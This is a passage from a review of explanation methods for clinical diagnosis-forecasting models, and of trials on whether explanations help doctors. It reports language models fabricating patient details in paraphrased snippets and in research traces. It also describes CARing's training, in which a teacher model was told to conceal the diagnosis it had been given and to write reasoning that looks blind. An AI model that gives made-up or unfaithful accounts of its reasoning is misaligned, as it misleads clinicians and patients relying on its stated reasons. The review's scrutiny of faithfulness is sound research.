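The average score is 0.8, which gives a combined risk of 20%. This is lower than the risk from either of the first two snippets because averaging dilutes strong evidence. An uninformative fourth snippet with a score of zero would lower it further, to 17%. McInerney and colleagues noticed that the risks for single snippets looked inflated, possibly because strong snippets have to offset uninformative ones. They told the clinicians who tested the system to judge mainly whether a snippet moved the risk in the right direction.

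This explanation is faithful from the snippet onwards, because nothing else about the patient enters the sum. The additive model also predicted about as well as opaque models that received the same text. However, a clinician who checked 42 snippets that the language model had put in its own words found that five were wholly or partly made up. One reported a bleeding lesion in the colon that, according to the note, the patient no longer had. Before this check, the clinicians had rated three of the five as useful.

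Four clinicians from the research team tested the system on 24 patient records. They spent about three minutes on each record, estimated the risks themselves and then looked at the top snippets. They rated 38% of the snippets useful or very useful, compared with 26% when the system showed original sentences from the notes. In seven cases, the evidence changed a clinician's estimate. Two of these changes raised the estimated risk of a condition that a later note confirmed. The other five involved conditions that later notes didn't confirm, and most of these changes also raised the estimate. The system may therefore help clinicians catch more diagnoses but also lead to more false alarms, though seven cases are too few to tell.

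### EviCare: a deep model briefs a language model

Newer systems ask the language model to make the forecast as well as find the evidence. Left to themselves, language models mostly repeat diagnoses that are already in the record. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCare*, try to correct this by giving the language model the output of a deep model trained on patient records:

1. A deep model, either RETAIN or the newer BoxLM, scores every diagnosis category, and EviCare keeps the highest-scoring ones as candidates. About 50 candidates worked best.
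2. EviCare sorts the patient's past diagnoses by the deep model's scores.
3. For each candidate that would be new to the patient, it looks up which of the patient's past diagnoses most often occurs in the same people in the training data. It writes the pair as a link, such as "hypertension ⇒ pulmonary heart disease".
4. The language model Qwen3-8B receives the candidates, the sorted history and the links, then ranks the candidates and gives reasons.

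The table shows the share of correct diagnoses among the top ten, in tests where the deep models had only 5% of the training data. For patients with fewer than ten diagnoses to find, the team divided by the number of diagnoses instead of by ten.

| | New diagnoses, MIMIC-III | New diagnoses, MIMIC-IV | All diagnoses, MIMIC-III | All diagnoses, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 2.8% | 6.4% | 47.0% | 50.4% |
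| BoxLM alone | 16.5% | 15.1% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| EviCare with BoxLM | 24.4% | 16.9% | 51.7% | 55.0% |

The links in step 3 clearly influence the forecasts. Without them, EviCare's result for new diagnoses on MIMIC-III falls from 24.4% to 14.3%. A doctor who reads such a link therefore sees information that the language model was given and, on average, used.

But the links don't show why the deep model proposed a candidate. They come from a separate count of how many patients had both conditions, which ignores the order of the diagnoses and favours common ones. Suppose that 300 of 2,000 patients with hypertension also have heart failure, as do 120 of 200 patients with kidney disease. EviCare would cite hypertension to explain the invented patient's heart failure, because 300 is more than 120, even though heart failure is four times as common among the patients with kidney disease.

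The sorting in step 2 has a similar problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe it as ranking past diagnoses by their contribution to the prediction, but their formula ranks them by the score for each one appearing again at the next visit. A kidney diagnosis could contribute heavily to a heart failure forecast even if it is unlikely to appear again.

They judged the explanations through a case study of one patient, whose history included pancreatitis, heart failure, complications of surgery and a heart attack. EviCare found five of the ten diagnoses at the next visit, and Qwen3-8B and BoxLM found three each. The case study shows reasons only for EviCare's correct forecasts, so the wrong forecast below comes from Qwen3-8B alone:

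| Forecast | Reason given, in short | Recorded at the next visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease (EviCare) | The patient has had a heart attack, which points to diseased coronary arteries. | Yes |
| Essential hypertension (EviCare) | Pancreatitis causes inflammation throughout the body, which raises blood pressure. | Yes |
| Pulmonary heart disease (Qwen3-8B) | Heart failure can raise the pressure in the lungs, which strains the heart. | No |

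The reason given for the wrong forecast is medically sounder than the reason given for the second correct one. Heart failure often does raise the pressure in the lungs. Essential hypertension, however, is high blood pressure without an identifiable cause, so naming pancreatitis as the cause contradicts the diagnosis. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues fault Qwen3-8B because the record contained no sign of high pressure in the lungs, yet accept the pancreatitis explanation as a known mechanism. If the researchers, who knew the outcomes, found the weaker reason more convincing, a doctor who doesn't know the outcome can hardly use such reasons to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

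### A rationale and sources for every code

Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research*, add evidence from outside the record. Their system, ICD-Deepresearch, searches the web and the medical literature before it settles on a forecast:

1. SparseEHR, a deep model trained on coded records, lists 20 likely codes. GPT-5 separately makes its own list from the full record, including earlier notes.
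2. In two rounds of research, language models propose further codes to add to SparseEHR's list. They tie each one to a clue in the patient's record and search for sources that connect the clue with the code. Another check is meant to reject a code if the record lacks the clue, the sources don't support the connection or the code doesn't fit exactly.
3. GPT-5 ranks the candidates from both lists and the research together.
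4. Once the ranking is final, a separate step writes a rationale for each code, with a statement of uncertainty and citations.

Wang and colleagues tested the forecasts on 7,496 patients from MIMIC-III and 62,537 from MIMIC-IV. On MIMIC-III, 24.6% of the top 20 codes were correct and recall@20 was 35.1%, compared with 22.8% and 32.5% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. On MIMIC-IV, the figures were 25.1% and 48.3%, compared with 22.2% and 31.6% for GPT-5. The large gain in recall on MIMIC-IV is hard to explain, because the forecasts had only 5.0 correct codes per patient, compared with 4.4 for GPT-5.

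About 15 of the 20 codes per patient are therefore wrong, partly because many patients have fewer than 20 diagnoses to find. The system is designed to give a rationale for all 20, so most of the rationales a doctor reads would support a diagnosis that staff didn't record at the next visit. But the evaluation covered only rationales for correct codes. GPT-5 scored these from 0 to 5 on medical soundness, basis in the patient's record, relevance to the next visit, match with the code's exact meaning, and handling of uncertainty. They scored lowest on relevance to the next visit. GPT-5 had access to the true codes during scoring and had written some of the rationales, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not independent clinical validation. The rationales also came from a version of the system with a simpler final ranking.

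Two physicians rated the retrieved documents but not the rationales. They found 51% of the documents useful on MIMIC-III and 68% on MIMIC-IV, compared with 22% and 39% for GPT-5 with web search.

A correct forecast can come with a rationale that describes the wrong condition. In one case, GPT-5, working without the research steps, correctly predicted O34.13, the code for the care of a pregnant patient with a benign tumour of the womb. The patient's record mentioned such a tumour, but GPT-5's rationale described the code as one for a scar on the womb. ICD-Deepresearch avoided this mistake because it gives the writer the official title of each code.

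Citations don't solve the problem either. For correct codes, only 58 of 499 rationales on MIMIC-III and 8 of 577 on MIMIC-IV cited an independent source for the clinical connection. Most of the other citations only defined the code. A doctor can learn what a forecast of heart failure means from a definition, but not why to expect it in this patient.

Some of the system's saved working also contains facts about patients that don't appear in the coded record it started from, such as a cholesterol value of 162, daily use of a stomach drug and years of back pain. The system then found genuine medical literature to go with them. A doctor who follows such a citation would find an article that supports a general claim, and might not notice that the patient never had the symptom. Wang and colleagues propose tying every clue to a fixed passage in the record before any search begins. A doctor or a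 simple program could then check that the passage exists.

The final step begins only after the ranking is complete, so its text can't have influenced the forecast. That text could still report the evidence that did, since the writer receives the clues and sources saved during the research. To measure how much this material affects the ranking, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same candidate codes with and without it. With the material, the F1 score was 0.12 points higher on MIMIC-III, well within the margin of error, and 1.9 points higher on MIMIC-IV. The research may still help by adding candidates, but the sources made little difference to which of the listed codes GPT-5 chose.

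### Reasons written with the answer in hand

CARing, the language model from the first section, seems to avoid this problem. It writes a paragraph of reasoning about a patient's history before it ranks diagnoses, so the reasoning can affect the forecast. But Zhang, Fang and colleagues taught CARing to write these paragraphs in a way that makes them hard to interpret as explanations.

A larger "teacher" model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the example paragraphs. It received a patient's past visits and one diagnosis that staff recorded at the next visit. Its instructions were to use this diagnosis as private guidance, never mention having been given one, and "reason as if predicting blindly". CARing then learned to produce the teacher's paragraph and the diagnosis from the history alone.

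In the published example, the record of the patient's first visit lists an unruptured aneurysm (a bulge in a brain artery), bleeding around the brain, headache, visual discomfort and iron-deficiency anaemia. The record of the second visit lists bleeding again and complications from a device implanted in the nervous system. The hidden diagnosis was the aneurysm. According to the teacher's paragraph, the aneurysm "could represent the underlying lesion being monitored" and the anaemia is less closely related.

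This reads like a doctor reasoning forward from the history, but the teacher was given the diagnosis it had to reach. If the hidden diagnosis had been the anaemia, the same instructions would probably have produced a paragraph that emphasised it. The training data vary the diagnosis in this way, pairing each history with every diagnosis from the next visit in turn. A history followed by a visit with 12 diagnoses yields 12 paragraphs, each of which can select different evidence from the same record.

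Zhang, Fang and colleagues give two reasons for the method. The hidden diagnosis helps the teacher identify which patterns in the history may be relevant, and the finished paragraphs train CARing to reason before it answers, which its earlier training did not ensure. Using the hidden diagnosis also makes sense for teaching a model to forecast, because without it the teacher would often have written explanations for the wrong diagnosis. The teacher's own top ten predictions include less than a third of the diagnoses at the next visit.

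CARing's example paragraphs all lead to diagnoses that really followed, and none covers a case where the evidence looked convincing but the diagnosis did not follow. This biases its explanations of forecasts towards good stories. Its paragraphs for wrong forecasts will probably sound much like those for correct ones, and a persuasive case for a wrong forecast could do more harm than no explanation.

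Later training further weakens the connection between the text and the answer. In the next stage, CARing writes several paragraphs for the same patient, each ending in one diagnosis, and is rewarded for correct diagnoses, with less credit for repeated ones. The reward doesn't depend on whether the paragraphs describe the history accurately. The researchers also keep paragraphs that CARing has written, replace the diagnosis at the end with another one from the patient's next visit, and train CARing to give that answer instead. A paragraph that gives reasons to expect heart failure may therefore end with a diagnosis of urinary infection. This step improved the forecasts, raising Recall@30 on MIMIC-III from 40.3% to 46.0%, but it also trains the model to give answers that its stated reasons may not support.

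CARing writes several paragraphs, ranks possible diagnoses after each one, and merges the rankings into the final forecast, so the forecast doesn't come from any single paragraph. A doctor who wants to know why heart failure is ranked seventh would have to read all of them, and perhaps none discusses heart failure.

Writing the paragraphs changes the forecast. Right after CARing was trained to write them, its Recall@30 was 43.9% when it forecast diagnoses directly and 39.5% when it wrote its reasons first. Writing first became the better option only after later training. But a change in accuracy doesn't show that the diagnoses named in a paragraph caused it. Zhang, Fang and colleagues caution that a plausible chain of reasoning can omit factors that influenced the prediction, and that possible side effects of the hidden guidance need closer study. Until someone has done that work, a CARing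 paragraph is best read as a list of earlier diagnoses that would fit the forecast.

### Agreement with experts is a different test

One way to judge a written explanation is by whether an expert would reason the same way. *T-FIX* (2025), a benchmark for explanations written by language models, measures this in seven specialist domains. Experts in each domain helped establish what a good explanation should take into account, and the benchmark scores how well a model's explanation matches those expectations.

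This is useful to know, since some of the clinicians in Toronto wanted a model to reason roughly as they do, but it does not measure faithfulness. Suppose a model forecasts heart failure for the invented patient mainly because the patient comes in often, but its written explanation cites kidney disease and breathlessness as signs of a failing heart. A cardiologist would agree with the explanation, so it would score well for expert agreement even though it omits the real reason. An explanation that cited the number of visits would be faithful, and the cardiologist would reject it. It would still be more valuable, because it would show the hospital that the forecast has a weak basis.

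Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something and running the model again, as Yu and colleagues did for SHy. Zhang, Fang and colleagues propose two such tests as future work. The first compares a diagnosis's score with and without the written reasoning, using the same model and history. In the second, researchers alter selected evidence in the history or the text and see whether the forecast changes. If deleting the kidney diagnosis hardly changed the risk of heart failure, for example, a sentence about the kidneys was probably not the reason for the forecast. A clear drop would support the sentence. Researchers would also have to delete diagnoses that the text doesn't mention, because an explanation can name a real influence and still leave out a larger one.

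## The case for testing models rather than explaining them

Some doctors, statisticians and computer scientists argue that a hospital should judge a forecasting model as it judges a drug or a blood test, by how well it works on patients. They dispute the assumption that doctors should see reasons with a forecast, which is shared by researchers who build explanations into a model, add them afterwards or have a language model write them. They also argue that explanations of single forecasts can make decisions worse.

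### The argument against explaining single forecasts

The best-known version of the argument is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. Cinà, Röber and colleagues disagree with it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), but summarise its central distinction between two uses of explanation methods. The methods can be useful for studying how a model behaves across many patients, but they are much less useful for one patient, because users often can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and have to fall back on unwarranted intuition.

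An explanation that lists the invented patient's kidney disease and breathlessness would convince a doctor whether or not the model had used them. It would be just as convincing if the model had used them but the patient's heart were healthy. The doctor learns that the explanation fits medical knowledge, but learns little about whether to trust this forecast more than the model's others.

Developers are in a better position than doctors because they can examine explanations for thousands of patients. Someone who knows how a dataset was put together can also follow up an odd pattern that a doctor with one patient can't, such as the high rank of COPD in the asthma study by Du and colleagues.

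Babic and colleagues published a related critique in *Science* in 2021. They call what people gain from a post hoc explanation "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. The original model still makes the decision, and the explanation gives users the false impression that they understand it better.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that people find it hard not to read an explanation as a statement about causes. As a result, an explanation that agrees with what a doctor already believes can strengthen confidence in a bad forecast, and one that conflicts with medical knowledge may lead the doctor to dismiss a good forecast. For example, a doctor might ignore a correct warning of a heart attack because Doctor XAI listed the absence of diabetic nerve damage among the reasons.

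The paper argues that trust should instead come from two kinds of test. A validation study compares a model's forecasts with what happened to patients it was not trained on, preferably at other hospitals. If the model gives each of 1,000 such patients a 27% risk of heart failure, about 270 of them should develop it. An impact study checks whether decisions improve when doctors and patients have the forecasts.

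*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Opponents of the requirement point out that doctors already prescribe acetaminophen and metformin because the drugs work, although how they work is partly unclear. London, one of the most cited opponents, argues that results from rigorous testing are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.

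This standard is demanding. Few of the models in Hama's review had been through even the first kind of test in other settings or populations, so a hospital that accepted the sceptics' argument would have to reject most of them, whether or not they came with explanations.

### What defenders of explanations reply

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* has four authors, three of whom also conducted the Dutch interviews in *Clinicians’ Voice*. It concedes that explanations can be wrong, that users misread them and that there is no agreed way to measure their quality. But it argues that the objection about single patients applies mainly to images. A pixel means nothing on its own, so if a method highlights the area around a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in that area. Each input in a health record has a clear meaning, so if an explanation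 singles out a patient's body mass index and blood glucose, a clinician can consider whether those are sensible reasons.

This reply is only partly convincing for diagnosis codes. A doctor can check that the kidney diagnosis is in the chart and that it is correct, which is an advantage over a highlighted patch of pixels. But the code may affect the forecast for reasons other than the disease itself. In Delphi-2M, an old hospital diagnosis could raise a forecast because it showed that hospital data were available for that person. Similarly, the doctor can't tell from "chronic kidney disease, 0.5" whether the score reflects the strain on the patient's heart or the frequent specialist visits that lead to more of a kidney patient's conditions being recorded.

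Cinà and colleagues also argue that hospitals can demand both testing and explanations instead of choosing between them. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat in practice. Explanations could help developers discard a medically implausible model before it reaches a trial. Sceptics could accept this use by developers, because the dispute is about what to show a doctor who is looking at one patient.

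Another objection is that good test results may not carry over to a new hospital. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left many images too bad for the model to grade. Models that use diagnosis codes face a similar risk, because hospitals code differently. Blackman and Veerapen answer that explanations don't fix this, since a model can still be wrong when its explanations look sensible. They would rather have developers publish how they trained and tested the model, so that doctors can check whether patients like theirs were included. That works for differences that somebody thought to document, but explanations might still help staff notice an unexpected one, for instance if many forecasts suddenly depended on a code that the new hospital enters by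 default.

The reply closest to what clinicians say in interviews is that doctors have a duty to justify their decisions. Some authors in Blackman and Veerapen's review argue that doctors can't take responsibility for acting on a forecast if they don't know the reasons for it. When the doctor and the model disagree, the doctor has no way to tell which of them is right, and may follow the model just to avoid blame. If the patient is harmed and sues, the doctor may struggle to show that following the model was reasonable.

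Blackman and Veerapen disagree, arguing that the question in such a case is whether the doctor's decision process was reasonable, and that a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. To them, using a model means consulting it, which doesn't require agreeing with it. They compare forecasts to clinical guidelines, which doctors use without giving up their own judgment. About half of the recommendations in those guidelines are based on expert opinion alone. They reject the more common comparison with MRI scanners because the radiologists who interpret the images understand the physics behind them.

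A doctor could justify a heart ultrasound for the invented patient in two ways. The doctor could point to the chart, since kidney disease and new breathlessness are grounds for the scan no matter how the model reached its forecast. An explanation helps by directing the doctor to the right entries, even if it isn't faithful. The doctor could also cite the model's record, for example that 27 of every 100 patients with this score at the same hospital later developed heart failure, which requires a local validation study but no explanation.

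The difficult case is a high forecast for a patient whose chart shows no obvious reason for it. Someone sceptical of explanations would act on the forecast because the model had been tested, but many clinicians would be reluctant to. A faithful explanation would be most valuable to them here, because it could reveal a pattern they had overlooked or a fault in the model, but it would also be hardest for them to judge.

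### An experiment with visit histories

Experiments can test whether explanations improve decisions, and Panigutti and colleagues ran one that closely resembles how next-visit forecasts are used. They recruited 45 healthcare workers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed data from 41: 26 nurses, 11 doctors and four people in other roles. They excluded the rest for failing an attention check or for giving a first estimate of 100%, which makes the main measure impossible to calculate.

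Each participant saw a patient's past visits and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the patient would have a heart attack in the near future. They then saw the model's forecast and made a second estimate. Each participant did this for two similar patients, once with the forecast alone and once with the forecast and Doctor XAI's explanation, in random order.

The main measure was the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that a participant moved:

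weight of advice = |F − I| / |A − I|

The weight a nurse gives to advice is |F − I| / |A − I|, where I is the initial estimate, F is the final estimate and A is the advice. Panigutti and colleagues set A to 100 because the model forecast a heart attack for every patient in the study. If a nurse first estimates 40% and then 60%, the weight is |60 − 40| / |100 − 40| = 20/60, or 0.33. The weight would be 0 if the nurse ignored the forecast and 1 if the nurse moved to 100%.

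The median weight was 0.33 with the explanation and 0.12 without it (p = 0.003). With a weight of 0.12, the nurse in the example would have moved only from 40% to about 47%. The explanation made no significant difference to how much confidence participants gained from the advice (p = 0.566), how much they said they trusted the system (p = 0.461) or how willing they were to use it (p = 0.231).

Panigutti and colleagues interpret the higher weight participants gave to the advice as greater implicit trust. It can't show better judgment, because they selected only patients for whom the forecast was correct. Anything that pushed participants towards 100% would have looked like an improvement, including a persuasive explanation with no connection to the model. The study would also have needed wrong forecasts to separate judgment from deference. Explanations that improved judgment would raise the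 weight of correct advice and lower the weight of wrong advice, while explanations that only made people more deferential would raise both.

The formula ignores direction, so a nurse who dropped from 40% to 20% in response to the forecast would also score 0.33. It also treats a forecast as a certainty by setting the advice to 100, although no participant should have been certain.

The written comments help explain why stated trust didn't rise. Almost everyone preferred the version with the explanation, but many found it overloaded and the ICD codes confusing. One participant wrote that it "just highlights the higher risk codes" and was not an explanation. Others wanted to know how much time had passed between visits, or how often the model was right. Participants who rated the explanation higher also reported more trust in the system (correlation 0.72). Panigutti and colleagues then redesigned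 the display to show the risk first. If the doctor asks for an explanation, it shows a plain sentence without codes, and the full grid of visits appears only after further clicks.

Reported trust also failed to match behavior in a 2026 pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, in which most participants were nurses. On average, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Trust ratings, such as those Brown and colleagues collected, are therefore a poor substitute for watching clinicians make decisions.

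### When the model is wrong

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 did not. Each reviewed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations marked areas of the patient's chest X-ray.

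Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher when they used a standard model with explanations than when they worked alone. With a systematically biased model, it fell by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate the harm. This supports the sceptics, because helping clinicians spot a biased model is one of the main purposes of explanations. But the explanations were highlighted areas of an image, which defenders also regard as the weakest kind. A biased model might be easier to catch if its explanations repeatedly included an irrelevant diagnosis by name, though the study did not test this. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour concludes that researchers need to develop better explanation tools.

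Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

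However, doctors and models often find the same cases difficult, so a doctor who makes the same error as the model has not necessarily over-relied on it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) allowed for this by also running the AI in consultations where physicians couldn't see it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for those who couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant. Without the second group, all 29 errors would have looked like over-reliance.

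### Whether explanations improve doctors' decisions

The larger recent trials include wrong advice and compare several kinds of explanation. The largest of these, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. Ghassemi, first author on the sceptics' paper, is one of the researchers.

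Participants saw either a bare prediction with the model's confidence or the same prediction with one of three explanations: a heat map over the photograph, similar images, or a paragraph written by a language model. The members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The model was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had the model's help:

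| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as would be expected if explanations made people defer more to the model. Written explanations were the most persuasive, and when the model was wrong, they lowered accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did.

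The physicians had the harder task of naming the condition without a list of options. They got 11.5% right on their own and 21.5 percentage points more with the model's help. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. One benefit of the written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI.

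Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. That may be true, but the physicians had so few correct answers to begin with that their accuracy could not have fallen much. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the model's wrong diagnosis would have deferred to the model without changing the score.

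Their separate measure of deference has a similar problem. They call participants "deferential" if they were never right when the model was wrong. This includes people who ignored the model but couldn't identify the condition themselves, so deferential participants would be expected to have done worse before seeing any advice, and they had. The measure is more informative about whether physicians should see the model's answer before or after giving their own. Among physicians given written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the model's answer first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer.

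The result most favorable to explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

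Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more than those given the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more than those given the list. Spitzer and colleagues think this is because the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow the advice and when to override it.

Their data on wrong advice only partly support that account. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice in 30.4% of cases, the plain advice in 30.6% and the first diagnosis on the list in 80.0%. Step-by-step reasoning was therefore much better than the list at helping radiologists reject an error, but no better than the plain diagnosis.

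Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning also came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 95.8% with the list. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where advice made the most difference.

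Other studies suggest that most of the benefit comes from the prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a review that rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The second increase was not statistically significant.

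*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) came close to directly comparing evidence of a model's performance with explanations of its advice. The 121 participants received the model's advice along with either figures on its performance, the contribution of each feature, or example cases. On average, participants in each group caught between 60% and 62% of strep cases, so by this measure the performance figures were as useful as either kind of explanation.

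Some evidence favors explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of how clinicians work with AI, cites a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect AI advice. Those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones than those who didn't. The effect of an explanation depends on its format, the task and the reader, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that explanations help or harm doctors.

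Explanations may also matter more when a tool is new. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The clinicians saw alerts for which two explanation methods gave different reasons, but they were not very concerned about the conflict as long as the alerts were accurate. The researchers conclude that explanations help establish trust at first but become less important as clinicians gain experience with a tool.

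That fits the sceptics' view that doctors come to trust a tool with a good record. But every alert in the interviews was correct, and the clinicians would have had to learn how accurate the tool was by seeing what happened to their patients. In intensive care, this takes hours. A doctor who receives a two-year forecast of heart failure may wait two years to find out whether it was right, and if the patient moves away, may never find out. Experience is therefore a much weaker check on long-term forecasts, so formal validation matters more and doctors may look to explanations for longer.

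None of these trials gave doctors wrong forecasts based on a history of visits. The experiment by Panigutti and colleagues used visit histories but only correct forecasts, while the trials with wrong advice mostly used images or short case descriptions. A doctor can look up a past diagnosis in the chart, so a wrong explanation may be easier to detect with visit histories than with images. It may also be more persuasive, because the diagnosis it cites is in the record.

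### What the law asks for

US law allows for both positions. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A model that doesn't meet this condition is still legal, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a medical device.

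The difference between a plausible and a faithful explanation matters for this condition. If a display lists sensible reasons that the model didn't use, the doctor can review an argument for expecting heart failure, but not the basis of the software's recommendation.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Panigutti and colleagues cited this duty, when it was still a proposal, as a reason to develop explanations, but it does not prescribe attribution or any other method. The act also requires instructions that cover a system's accuracy and limitations, which is closer to what the sceptics want. As adopted, it applies these duties to AI in regulated medical devices only from August 2027.

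Lawyers and ethicists also disagree about whether the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives patients a right to an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen write that supporters of such a right rely partly on a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding. They conclude that European fundamental rights rule out an unexplainable system that makes clinical decisions on its own, but not one that a clinician consults along with other evidence.

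## One visit at a time or the whole history

Most of the explanations described so far are per-visit explanations, which score each past visit, or each diagnosis within it, separately. A doctor can check these scores against the chart one entry at a time. But a forecast can also depend on how visits combine. Two diagnoses may matter only together, a problem may keep returning, or the patient may be getting steadily worse. A full-history explanation would show these relations, which separate scores can miss even when the method computes each one correctly.

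### When separate scores mislead

Suppose a model gives the invented patient a 5% risk of heart failure unless the record contains both visit 2, with the kidney disease, and visit 3, with the breathlessness. With both visits, the risk is 45%. The table compares this model with one in which each visit adds 20 points by itself:

| Visits in the record | Model that needs both | Model that adds them up |
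|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Visit 2 only | 5% | 25% |
| Visit 3 only | 5% | 25% |
| Both | 45% | 45% |

Shapley values give each visit 20 points in both models. Suppose the doctor knows that the breathlessness was only a passing chest infection. From a score of 20, the doctor would expect the risk without that visit to be 25%. This is correct for the model that adds the visits up, but in the model that raises the risk only when both are present, the risk would drop to 5%.

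If a model raises the risk only when both visits are present, removing either visit correctly gives a drop of 40 points. But a doctor could easily take this to mean that each visit adds 40 points by itself, when alone it adds none. To show that the effect depends on the combination, an explanation also needs to include the risk with both visits, minus the risk with each one alone, plus the risk with neither. This is 45 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 40 points for the model that needs both visits, and 45 − 25 − 25 + 5 = 0 for the model that adds their separate effects.

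Repeated diagnoses cause a different problem. Suppose another patient has chronic kidney disease coded at three visits, and the model raises its predicted risk from 5% to 30% if the diagnosis appears at all. Removing any one visit changes nothing, because the other two still contain the diagnosis, so every visit scores zero. The doctor would conclude that the kidney disease played no part in the forecast, although it accounts for the entire rise.

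Shapley values give each of the three visits about 8.3 of the 25 points, as if each repetition had raised the risk. A doctor relying on these scores who found that one of the three entries was a mistake would expect the risk to fall to about 22%, but it would stay at 30%. Doctor XAI avoids the zero scores by deleting related diagnoses from all visits at once, but this can't show whether the model responded to the repetition or just to the diagnosis.

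### Scoring groups of visits

An early answer was to score groups of visits as well as single ones. AlSaad, Malluhi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting patient-Specific risk prediction using contextual decomposition of BiLSTMs*, adapted a method that Murdoch and colleagues had developed for finding the phrases that determine the sentiment of a text. Contextual decomposition works on a trained recurrent network without changing it. The user chooses a group of visits, and the method splits the numbers inside the network into a part that comes solely from those visits, β, and a remainder, γ. The network's final summary of the patient is then β + γ, so the score for a condition splits as well:

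score = W · β + W · γ + b

W and b are the trained parameters of the final layer. If W = (2, 1), β = (0.6, 0.1) and γ = (0.2, 0.2), the chosen visits contribute W·β = 1.3 and the remainder contributes W·γ = 0.6.

The method can reveal when two visits matter only together because it assigns any effect that requires both the chosen visits and other visits to the remainder. For the model that needs both visits, an ideal split would give zero to visit 2, zero to visit 3 and 40 points to the two together. For the repeated kidney diagnosis, it would give 25 points to each visit alone and also 25 to all three together, so the doctor could tell that one appearance of the diagnosis was enough. Real scores are less tidy and use the network's internal scale instead of percentage points.

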